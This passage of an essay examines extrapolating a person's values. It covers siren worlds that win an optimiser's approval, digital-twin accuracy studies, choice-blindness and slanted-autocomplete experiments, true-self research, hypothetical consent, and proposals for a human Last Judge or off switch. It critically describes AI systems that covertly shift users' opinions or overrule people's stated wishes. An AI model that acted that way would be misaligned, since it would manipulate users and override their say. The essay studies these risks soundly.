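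The machine's methods might be subtle. The world could seem strange at first and then more appealing the longer the inspector looked, so that he felt he was coming to understand his own values more deeply. An extrapolator that trusted that feeling would again be relying on self-endorsement.

A machine need not be malicious to choose a siren world, one that looks good on inspection but hides something dreadful. If such worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will come across them, and it may well pick one if it selects whichever world scores highest on inspection. Many other top-scoring worlds would hide nothing dreadful but would score well because they are good at winning approval. People in a happy world spend little effort on looking happy to an observer, so that world may score lower than one where all effort goes into looking happy.

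The method of choosing matters. Suppose an extrapolator considers a million possible lives for Mara, of which a thousand would pass her inspection. Of those thousand, 999 are good, and one is terrible but would get the highest score. An extrapolator that picks at random from the thousand has a 0.1% chance of giving her the terrible life, while one that picks the highest score will give it to her every time.

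This suggests that the extrapolator should accept any life Mara would think really good rather than insist on the best. It could also search less. If it examined a random thousand of the million lives, it would have a 0.1% chance of including the terrible one, but about a 37% chance of finding no good life. A cleverer restriction is to consider only futures that follow from real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33.5 million futures. If sirens are far rarer than in the example, this search is unlikely to find one, provided nobody has designed any of the options to win approval.

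These methods work only if most of the outcomes that pass are good, and lowering the standard doesn't make that true. But they do remove one source of planted values, which is strong pressure to win Mara's approval. That pressure favours whatever can change what she approves of, even if the extrapolator has no aim of its own.

### How well models of individuals do now

All four steps rely on a model of the person, and researchers can now measure how good such models are. They usually give a large language model a lot of information about someone and ask it to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues did this with interviews of 1,052 people, in a paper now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives the main result, that the models reproduced the participants' answers to a long-running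 American social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people matched their earlier answers 80% of the time, for example, the models would match those answers 68% of the time.

Larger tests have produced less favorable results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the interview data behind the earlier figure are not public, and that nobody can fully judge the figure without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Familiar survey questions may also have been in the language model's training data.

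The researchers ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. The 1,784 participants had each already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic choices, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to a language model to create a "digital twin", then asked the twins and the participants the same new questions.

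Accuracy was scored from 0 to 1, according to how close each twin's answer was to the person's. The twins averaged 0.748, equivalent to missing by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and income, scored 0.746, which was statistically indistinguishable. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers therefore came from the general-purpose model rather than from information about the person.

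The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version and 0.08 for the version with no personal information. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

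These results are for twins made in 2025 by giving a model a long list of answers, and better methods or newer models may do much better. The kinds of error matter more here than the scores, and Peng and colleagues name five: too little individuality, stereotyping, uneven accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews this research, also lists a tendency for twins' answers to move towards those the underlying model would give anyway.

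Each of these errors could put something into an extrapolation that did not come from the person. Where the model knows too little about Mara, it fills the gap with predictions about people like her, or about people in general. If it makes her more rational than she is, it idealises her in a way that nobody chose. *Synthetic Personalities* also reports that bias grows as more of a simulated person's description comes from a language model. Almost all of a simulated year of reflection would come from the model, so if bias grows there too, a longer extrapolation might reflect Mara less and the model more.

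Predicting how groups differ is a different task from predicting what one person thinks. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that used no interviews or individual training records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, on a measure that counts a prediction of no difference as half right. A system like that could describe pensioners' views as a group very well and still be poor at predicting the views of any one pensioner.

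### Predicting answers is not extrapolating values

Even a perfect digital twin of a person would not tell an extrapolating system what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed perfect prediction, and their observer still could not tell Fred's wants from their opposites. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about their result, compares two theories of physics that make exactly the same predictions, so anyone who only wants predictions can use either. Two sets of preferences can also be "prediction-identical", but a helper who acts on the wrong set may do the reverse of what the person wants.

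The simplest way to extrapolate someone is to change the beliefs in a model of them and run it again. For this to work, the model has to represent the person's beliefs and wishes separately, as well as give correct outputs. A twin might predict that Fred would ask for box A without containing anything that corresponds to his belief about the diamond or his wish to have it, and then nobody could correct the belief while keeping the wish.

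A model can also contain far too little about a person. Somebody could imitate Mara using a table of how often each word follows each other word in her online posts. No method of extrapolation, however advanced, could derive a wiser Mara from that table, because nothing in it could develop. A modern language model contains vastly more, but it is unclear what would be enough. The two and a half hours of answers in Peng and colleagues' study may include what matters most about a person, or leave it out entirely.

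There is also no way to check the extrapolator's results. Peng and colleagues found the errors by asking the real people the same questions, but nobody can ask the Mara who has reflected for a thousand years. A strange answer would not show that the extrapolator had lost something essential about her, because an answer extrapolated that far would be strange even if the extrapolator had got everything right.

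### Running several extrapolators

One possible remedy is to have several teams build extrapolators separately, run them all on the same person, and discount whatever varies with the extrapolator. If four of five predict that Mara would want to keep her family's house and the fifth predicts that she would want to become a Buddhist nun, the wish to become a nun probably came from the fifth extrapolator and not from Mara.

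This works well against independent errors. Suppose each of five extrapolators has a 10% chance of planting a particular value. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five plant it is

0.1^5 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But now suppose they also share a source of error, such as the same training data, which has a 5% chance of planting the value in all of them at once. The chance that they all agree on a planted value is then at least 5%, or 5,000 times higher, and it would stay at least that high with a hundred extrapolators.

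Different extrapolators seem likely to share errors. Armstrong and Mindermann think people agree about what others want because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If extrapolators share those assumptions, they will agree about Fred whether or not anything in Fred supports their answer. Language models learn from much of the same text, and the answers of digital twins built on them shrink towards the underlying model's default predictions. Researchers have begun to compare twins made with different models, as in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). To judge whether this comparison helps, they would need to know how often different models are wrong about the same person in the same direction.

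The remedy of discounting what varies may also remove something true and unusual about Mara, if one extrapolator is better than the rest and detects what the others miss. Present-day models are worst at capturing what makes one person different from another. The comparison might leave mostly what people have in common and what the extrapolators have in common.

Peng and colleagues' model with no personal information suggests another check. The extrapolator could run its whole procedure on a blank profile, or on many very different people, and look for results that recur. If Fred, Mara and a blank profile all end up prizing the same kind of abstract beauty, that value probably came from the procedure. The check can't prove this, because people do share some values. A blank profile might also come out loving its family, and it would be absurd to conclude that the procedure planted Mara's love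 for hers. The check would at least identify which results could have come from the extrapolator alone, and those need other evidence before anyone attributes them to Mara.

Using extrapolators with deliberately different assumptions would help more than adding extrapolators with the same ones. One extrapolator could treat Fred's hatred as a mistake and another as a value. If their results differed, Fred would learn that his extrapolated will depended on that question, and he could say which description he recognised. His answer would be useful only if people are reasonably good at recognising their own values.

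## What experiments show about recognising one's own values

Psychologists have tested how well people recognise their own choices and opinions by giving them a false account of what they have just chosen or said and seeing whether they object.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In the first experiment on it, participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces from photographs, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, which recounts the experiment, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time. Some of them explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

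### Reversed moral opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, including mass surveillance of e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

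Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding the surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed with permitting it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

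Participants corrected 47.2% of the reversals, including some that they claimed to have noticed only when the experimenter questioned them afterwards, but 69% of participants missed at least one. The missed reversals were large, moving people's opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when people had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions did no better than the rest.

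Many participants then defended the opinion they had not held. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued against their original view at least once. The more extreme the false answer, the more strongly people tended to argue for it.

Someone who sees a rating in her own handwriting on her own form has good reason to trust it, and may suppose that she misread the question earlier, so we can't conclude that half of these people had no moral opinions. But a person reading an extrapolator's report about herself would be in much the same position. She would have reason to trust its source, and only her own sense of what she values to set against it.

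That sense might still be useful. Suppose Mara accepts 95% of true descriptions of her values (an invented figure) and 53% of reversed ones, about how often Hall's participants let a reversal pass. If half the descriptions she reads are reversed, 64% of those she accepts will be true, and 90% of those she rejects will be false. An extrapolator should therefore take her rejections seriously, but it learns much less from her acceptances. She might also do better if she saw the true and reversed descriptions side by side, which Hall's participants did not.

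### Opinions that stay changed

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of the session, so they could not see whether the reversed opinions would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) reported two experiments, the first with 140 participants, which showed that such opinions could last. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, an earlier conference paper from the same line of research, had reported changes in political preferences that were still present about a week later. These changes were largest when the researchers let people justify the false answer freely.

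1cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation’s Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes*, a set of study notes on the 2018 paper and a weaker source than the paper itself, also reports that about half the participants accepted the false answers. Those who had to argue for the false answers changed more than those who only acknowledged them. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking corrected more of the false answers, but those more involved in politics did not.

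The effect of arguing makes these opinions hard to classify. The experimenter gave participants no reasons for the new opinion, only the false information that they already held it. They came up with the reasons themselves, presumably from things they already believed or cared about. Someone who thinks people make their values by deciding what to stand for might say that these participants had made a new one. But the experimenter chose its direction by altering the form, and without that change the participants would have argued for the other side. By that measure the opinion was planted, even though the participants supplied the reasons for it.

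Asking people what they used to think may not uncover the change either. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had missed an alteration later tried to recall their original answers. In 68% of these cases, the recalled answer had moved towards the alteration, whereas people misreported unaltered answers only 19% of the time.

Some of the original opinion can apparently survive. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues that divided the left from the right. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the alterations, and the false answers affected how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no such change in voting intentions, but people were less confident about altered answers even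 when they had not noticed the alteration. An extrapolator that measured Mara's confidence might therefore detect a planted value that she would not report, although many genuine values are also tentative.

People may also find it easier to accept a planted value if it flatters them. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers led voters to believe that they had given moderate answers about the candidates, and the voters came to see themselves as more open-minded, at least for the moment. The researchers suspect that the result might have been different if they had called the same answers "wishy-washy".

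All these experiments changed single answers, and the longest followed people for about a week. A value such as Fred's love for his family is tied to habits, memories and other people. If someone gave him a form on which he seemed to say that he loathed them, he would soon have a great deal of evidence against it. But an extrapolator could also change the surrounding beliefs and memories, and no choice-blindness experiment has tested anything like that.

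### Writing with a slanted assistant

A writing assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence can influence people without telling them anything false about themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

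Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it favoured. On average they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they were not just pressing a key to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

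Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. A value that exaggerates what someone already thinks may therefore be harder to notice than one that contradicts it. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and about a fifth of those who disagreed, thought it had affected their argument.

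Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. They asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and found that the assistant's slant had affected even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. A follow-up, described in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, corrected this weakness by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. People who wrote without the assistant did not change their views.

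That experiment was one of two that Mor Naaman and his colleagues published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who had not accepted any suggestions. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

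The researchers told some participants beforehand, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but their attitudes still shifted. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". This poses a difficulty for Christman's test, which asks whether someone would have resisted a change if they had attended to it. A warned participant may well want to resist the influence but be unable to tell which of her thoughts it has affected.

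*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason why people who reject every suggestion can still change their minds. Writers with an opinionated assistant put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the assistant's. Someone who rejects a sentence about the cruelty of executions has still spent a few seconds thinking about cruelty, perhaps instead of remembering a victim she once read about.

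Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the idea at least began with him. This sensible precaution relies on the idea's history rather than on how it feels to him now. An extrapolator could similarly record Mara's opinions before showing her anything. She would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the record, since Hall's participants had also written down their own thoughts and their record was then altered.

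### Open persuasion

A good argument can change somebody's opinion without planting one, just as accurate reading changed Tomas's. To judge how troubling the writing assistants' effect is, it helps to know how much people's opinions change when somebody argues with them openly.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to an AI system moved ratings by about 13 points, talking to an elite competitive debater by 8.3, and talking to an ordinary person recruited online by 4.7. The debaters had prepared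 in advance and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

Most of the effect had worn off when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These results give some reason to doubt that a single conversation, or a single session with a writing assistant, would lastingly change what a person values. They are weaker evidence about a system that someone talks to every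 day.

Naaman's team found a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale, which is about an eighth of the distance from one end to the other. A shift of thirteen points out of a hundred is about the same. The issues, participants and methods all differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that influence people don't notice can move them about as far as open argument. The size of a change is therefore little help to an extrapolator in deciding whether someone planted it.

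Open argument doesn't guarantee good reasons either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. If an invented statistic changed Mara's opinion, an extrapolator can correct the statistic in its model of her and see whether her old opinion returns. It can't fix the problem this way if every suggestion she saw was true but the selection was slanted.

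### Which changes reveal the true self

People often say that a change has brought out someone's true self, meaning the deepest and most essential part of that person. An extrapolator might hope to use Fred's intuitions about his true self, or failing that his friends', to separate the hatred that is his own from the rest.

Moral traits matter most when people judge whether someone is still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols found in 2014 that people expected moral character to survive a soul's move into another body more than any other kind of trait. People were also most likely to say that someone was no longer the same person after a change in moral character. In 2015, they reported that friends and relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases made similar judgments. Another team has since replicated the 2014 research. An extrapolator that removed Fred's hatred would therefore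 alter the part of him that most people think makes him who he is.

However, people judge moral changes differently according to whether they approve of them. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought good than in behaviour they thought bad, and that what they counted as good depended on their own moral values. These studies were fairly small, with 130 participants in the first and 201 in the second.

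Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. Participants read about strangers who had changed, and said whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" shaped by society and other people. About 65% attributed the change to the true self when somebody overcame alcoholism, compared with only about 35% when somebody became an alcoholic. Across all the moral changes, participants clearly attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, but the difference was smaller than in the original study.

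Romantic partners and bosses were exceptions. For a romantic partner, the direction of the change made no significant difference. For a boss, the pattern reversed, and about 59% saw the true self in a change for the worse, compared with 44% for a change for the better. This may be because people find it easy to believe that a pleasant boss is pretending.

The judge's own politics had a much stronger influence than in the original. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to a belief in equality, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion. Conservatives gave 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. Both groups read the same descriptions of strangers, and each tended to see a stranger's true self emerging when the stranger came to agree with them.

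The philosopher Joshua Knobe has discussed a real case of this kind. Mark Pierpont felt homosexual desires but disapproved of them, following his church's teaching. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, members of the public tend to think the desires are the real Pierpont, while most philosophers place his real self in the values he endorses. Frankfurt's account would support the philosophers' view. The replication suggests that many people's answers would depend more on what they think of homosexuality than on a theory of the self.

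*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) reports that people's judgments about what somebody values, and about whether he has shown weakness of will, also depended on whether they themselves thought his behaviour was good. An extrapolator has to make both judgments about Fred. If it learned to make them from human examples, it might learn this tendency too.

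Strohminger acknowledges in *A friendly desultory philippic* that it is an open question whether ideas about the true self are the same in every culture. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* offers some evidence that they are similar. It found belief in a good true self in three cultures that emphasise ties between people, and even among misanthropes.

These studies mostly asked people about strangers in very short stories, not about themselves. But people also tend to think well of their own true selves, so Lena may conclude that her technician uncovered the person she had always been. Nobody has tested this with a value as firmly implanted as hers.

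The findings also cast some doubt on philosophers' examples. Most readers agree with Yudkowsky that the Fred who hates nobody is the real one, but this may be because they disapprove of murder. When manipulators turn the kindly Beth into a copy of Charles Manson, readers readily agree that the new values are not hers. A useful test would be to ask the same readers about manipulators who turn Manson into a copy of Beth. If they thought his new kindness was more his own than her new cruelty was hers, they would be responding to the goodness of the values, because both people's values changed in the same way.

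Fred's friends could still be useful witnesses, but their agreement that his hatred is not really part of him is weak evidence for an extrapolator, because they would be inclined to think so anyway. Stronger evidence would come from a friend who deplored the hatred and still insisted that it was Fred's own.

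## Who may act on an extrapolated will

Suppose an extrapolator correctly works out what Fred would want if he knew more and had become more like the person he hopes to be, and the result really is Fred's own will, with nothing planted in it. If Fred hears the result and rejects it, anyone who still wants to act on it needs a further argument, because knowing a man well does not usually give anyone the right to overrule him.

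### Berlin on the real self

In his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described how people persuade themselves that they have this right. The reasoning starts with the harmless wish to be one's own master. Someone who gives in to a craving and regrets it may feel that he has two selves, one that should be in charge and one that needs controlling. He identifies with the first and calls it his reason, his higher nature or his "real" self. The self that other people meet, with its passing desires, then seems less important.

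Berlin accepts that a government is sometimes justified in coercing people for the sake of public health, which they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. This implies, at most, that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the people coercing them. But the government might go further and claim that their real selves already want what it is doing to them, whatever they say. On that view it isn't coercing anyone, so it can bully and even torture people in the name of their real selves while telling them that they are free.

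Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. A doctor who forces treatment on a patient but thinks he has "really" agreed sees nothing to justify. If she admitted to using force, she would have to justify it, and other people could ask whether she tried persuasion first.

Saying that Fred "really" wants box B comes close to this mistake. Arbital avoids it by putting an asterisk after "want" when the word refers to what people would want after extrapolation. We can then say that Fred wants box A but wants* box B, without pretending that he asked for B. Berlin objects to people who ignore this distinction.

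Berlin describes how a tribe, a church or a state can also come to count as its members' real self, and impose its will on them in the name of their own higher freedom. A correspondent with libertarian views had a similar worry about extrapolating the will of humankind as a whole, and told Yudkowsky that it did not sound right for the result to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that the procedure could in theory do terrible things, but argued that writing in a guarantee of individual freedom would impose the programmers' own view on everyone. His argument was about who should decide, and he did not disguise the coercion by claiming that those individuals would secretly have consented.

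### Consent that nobody gave

A more modest defence is that although Fred has not consented, he would under better conditions, and that this is good enough. People reason this way about emergencies. If an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, doctors give it to her, and it seems natural to explain that she would have agreed.

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection in 1973, in a criticism of Rawls. He was writing about contracts, but applied to consent, his point is that hypothetical consent is no consent at all, rather than a weak kind of it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains that consent is a power, and a power has its effect only when somebody uses it. If Fred's friend sells Fred's bicycle without asking, the friend can't defend the sale by saying that a better-informed Fred would have accepted the price.

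Another objection is that hypothetical consent makes no difference even when it seems relevant. The patient would consent because she wants to go on living and cares about people and projects, and those reasons seem sufficient for the doctor to act. Enoch sets out the argument in steps, which in her case run as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of her reasons for living.
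3. If A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons for living.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Together the objections create a dilemma, which Enoch bases on a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. If consent matters because it involves a person's will, hypothetical consent fails, because the person has not willed anything. If it matters because it shows that the person has good reasons, those reasons are sufficient without it. An extrapolator faces the same choice. It should ask Fred if the aim is to respect his will. If the aim is to promote his good, it should argue about what is good for him without claiming his permission.

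According to Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, Dworkin's attack led social contract theorists to avoid asking how an imaginary agreement could bind anyone and to concentrate on using it to justify moral and political principles. Justifying principles is of little use to an extrapolator that intends to do something to a particular person.

### Two ways to respect a person's autonomy

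Enoch, who also raised the objection about the watch, thinks these arguments prove too much. He imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids her to accept blood. Neither patient has agreed or refused, and he stipulates that surviving would be equally good for both. Treating one still seems morally different from treating the other. Enoch is not sure the difference makes the second transfusion wrong, but he is sure it matters. The natural explanation is that only the first patient would have agreed.

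He therefore accepts the argument through step 4 but rejects step 5. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist explaining what the substance does may need to know only that it is soluble. Similarly, the patient might agree because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor may need to know only that she would agree. A doctor can respect the Christian Scientist's refusal without thinking that her religion gives anybody a good reason to refuse blood.

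This reply suits some extrapolations better than others. Enoch thinks it may work for conditions such as "if she were conscious" or "if he were well informed", where it doesn't matter why the person would agree. It is less likely to work for "if he were rational", because that may just be a way of asking what there is good reason to do. The reply covers Fred's choice of box B, but it is less clear that it covers his giving up the murder of Steve. If the extrapolator discounts Fred's hatred because he hopes to be rid of it, the result still depends on him. But if it discounts the hatred because hatred is a bad reason to kill, the argument no longer relies on his consent.

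Enoch thinks doctors should care what an unconscious patient would have said because they should respect their patients' autonomy. He thinks autonomy covers two values, sovereignty and nonalienation. Sovereignty is having the final say over matters that are one's own to decide. Nonalienation is living in keeping with one's deep commitments, which are those that one identifies with and that are central to who one is.

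His example of sovereignty is a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk and insists, because it is his body. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though nothing he deeply cares about depends on the salt. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions, because she ought to respect the decision he actually made.

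Hypothetical consent can therefore serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. Enoch admits that sovereignty is sometimes more complicated. If a composer seems to have made a slip in a score, correcting it may respect her final say. But if she insists that it is not a slip, the players can only argue with her or overrule her. They might overrule her for the sake of her deeper musical aims, but they could not plausibly claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

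How much it matters to have the final say, or to live by one's deep commitments, depends on the subject. Enoch thinks the final say matters so much in sex that no merely hypothetical consent could make sex permissible. In politics, he thinks people care about both values, and he warns that letting a state decide which of its citizens' commitments are deep might be dangerous.

### Nora awake and Nora unconscious

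Nora's case shows that an act can respect one of the two values and violate the other. She refuses a hip operation because she wrongly believes that it usually fails, but she wants above all to walk without pain. Operating against her will would not conflict with anything she deeply cares about, but it would take away her final say. The surgeon may show her the real success rate, more than once if necessary. If she still refuses, the fact that she would agree if she were better informed does not permit him to operate.

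Her refusal would deserve even more weight if it came from a religious conviction, because operating would then wrong her in both ways. Enoch contrasts two conscious patients, one who acts from an anxiety that he does not identify with and one who is a committed Christian Scientist. Giving either of them a transfusion without consent is a problem, but giving one to the Christian Scientist is worse.

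Now suppose Nora is unconscious after a fall, the operation cannot wait, and nobody has ever asked her about it. She has made no decision for the surgeon to overrule. The choice should depend on which treatment fits her life. She would agree to the operation if she knew its success rate, and that is a good reason to operate.

It is harder to say what the surgeon should do if Nora refused yesterday and fell unconscious this morning. Enoch says that sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious, but the patients he describes had not already decided about the treatment. Nora had, and people who write wills expect their decisions to hold after they can no longer repeat them. But her decision rested on a mistake. The surgeon should certainly wait if she is likely to wake in time. If he can't wait, he might be justified in operating, but he would be overruling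 her for the sake of what she cares about, and he should tell her so when she wakes.

Another of Enoch's cases shows why waiting matters. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unstable. The only person nearby speaks a different language and holds him back until an interpreter can arrive. The man objects, but restraining him still seems permissible. I think one reason is that the restraint burdens him little. He hears the facts within minutes and can then decide again, whereas Nora could not decide again after an operation.

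Injustice can also shape a refusal. Perhaps Nora grew up among people who taught girls that their pain did not matter, and she still feels that an operation would be a fuss. On Enoch's account in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, a preference is not autonomous if an injustice helped cause it in a certain way. That may be a reason to doubt that her refusal is free, but it does not give the surgeon the final say. If it did, the people who had suffered the most injustice would lose the most control over their own lives.

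### Limits for friends and for machines

Under Yudkowsky's rule for friends, Fred's "I still disagree" settles the matter, which protects Fred's sovereignty in practice. Yudkowsky adds that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, and he allows exceptions such as parents and children. But his reason for the rule is that people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. That reason doesn't explain why Enoch's daughter ought to pass the salt even if she is right about it and has no wish to meddle.

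This difference matters more as extrapolators improve. If a machine predicted Fred accurately and had no urge to run his life, Yudkowsky's reason for deferring to Fred would no longer apply, but Enoch's still would.

For machines, Yudkowsky wanted distant extrapolations to count more as warnings than as commands, but he partly withdrew this rule later in the same essay. He worried that demanding so much agreement for any positive step would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He instead left the rule for humankind to adopt later if it chose, and kept the original passage to show he was still working on the problem.

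Even in its original form, the rule would not give Fred the final say, because a warning becomes a prohibition when a machine enforces it. If a remote Fred regretted every salty dinner, the machine could stop the actual Fred from eating any. When a choice affects only Fred's own life, the machine could respect his sovereignty by telling him about the regret and then giving him the salt.

Yudkowsky, however, would like the machine to "shut up and help" rather than explain itself. He thinks that if the machine argued with people or showed them its reasoning, it would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies. If everyone just consulted their extrapolated volition, the extrapolation might show that they had no other way to answer a question. The machine's silence protects people from deferring to it, but without an explanation they cannot easily object to its help.

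Two of his other suggestions reduce the problem. The machine could set a few background rules that people can learn and understand, and leave the details of their lives to them. Control could also pass gradually to direct voting, as people became wise enough for their actual decisions to match their extrapolated ones. Until then, their present decisions would have some weight, but a predictable future horror could outweigh them.

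### Who checks the result

Yudkowsky also considers having a tolerant, broad-minded person, whom he calls the Last Judge, review the predicted outcome before the machine acts. The Last Judge would return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky leaves the question of whether such a judge is necessary to a future theory of safe AI.

His main doubt is whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. Even a very good future would contain something shocking, so a judge who rejected everything shocking would also reject moral progress.

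Allowing only a yes or a no keeps the judge from redesigning the future to suit himself. Yudkowsky puts the principle as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But somebody who can keep switching off and trying again is also steering. He would allow about three attempts at defining the procedure, and calculates the influence this gives the programmers as

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, enough to pick one of sixteen outcomes. Arbital adds that a project needing a dozen attempts would probably end up with the first version whose flaws were all hidden, rather than a flawless one.

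Arbital describes a trade-off in checking an extrapolated will before acting on it. Checking can catch dangerous faults, but it also tempts people to override results they dislike. Ancient Greeks might have rejected their own extrapolated will because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused to look in order to avoid that temptation, they might have missed a fault that destroyed them. One extreme remedy is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects the result, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust it.

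Another remedy replaces the human judge with a further extrapolation. The machine works out whether the project's contributors, once extrapolated, would approve the extrapolated will of everyone. If they would not, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors would reject this version too, the machine shuts down.

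This might catch a disaster, but it gives no actual person a say. An idealised group approves the wishes of an idealised humankind, which won't reassure someone who doubts the whole method. The Last Judge is at least a real person, though someone other than Fred. When an extrapolation concerns only Fred's life, Fred could be his own Last Judge. He would sometimes refuse things that a wiser Fred would love, just as people in 1800 would have refused much of the future. But nobody else's future depends on his answer, so the argument against giving him a veto is much weaker.

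### Constraints that an idealised self cannot remove

A veto is of limited use to someone who has been misled about what he is vetoing. In their workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would therefore forbid some conduct regardless of what anyone's extrapolated self wanted. They think an AI system should aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No benefit can outweigh a constraint, so the system refuses if it cannot help without breaking one.

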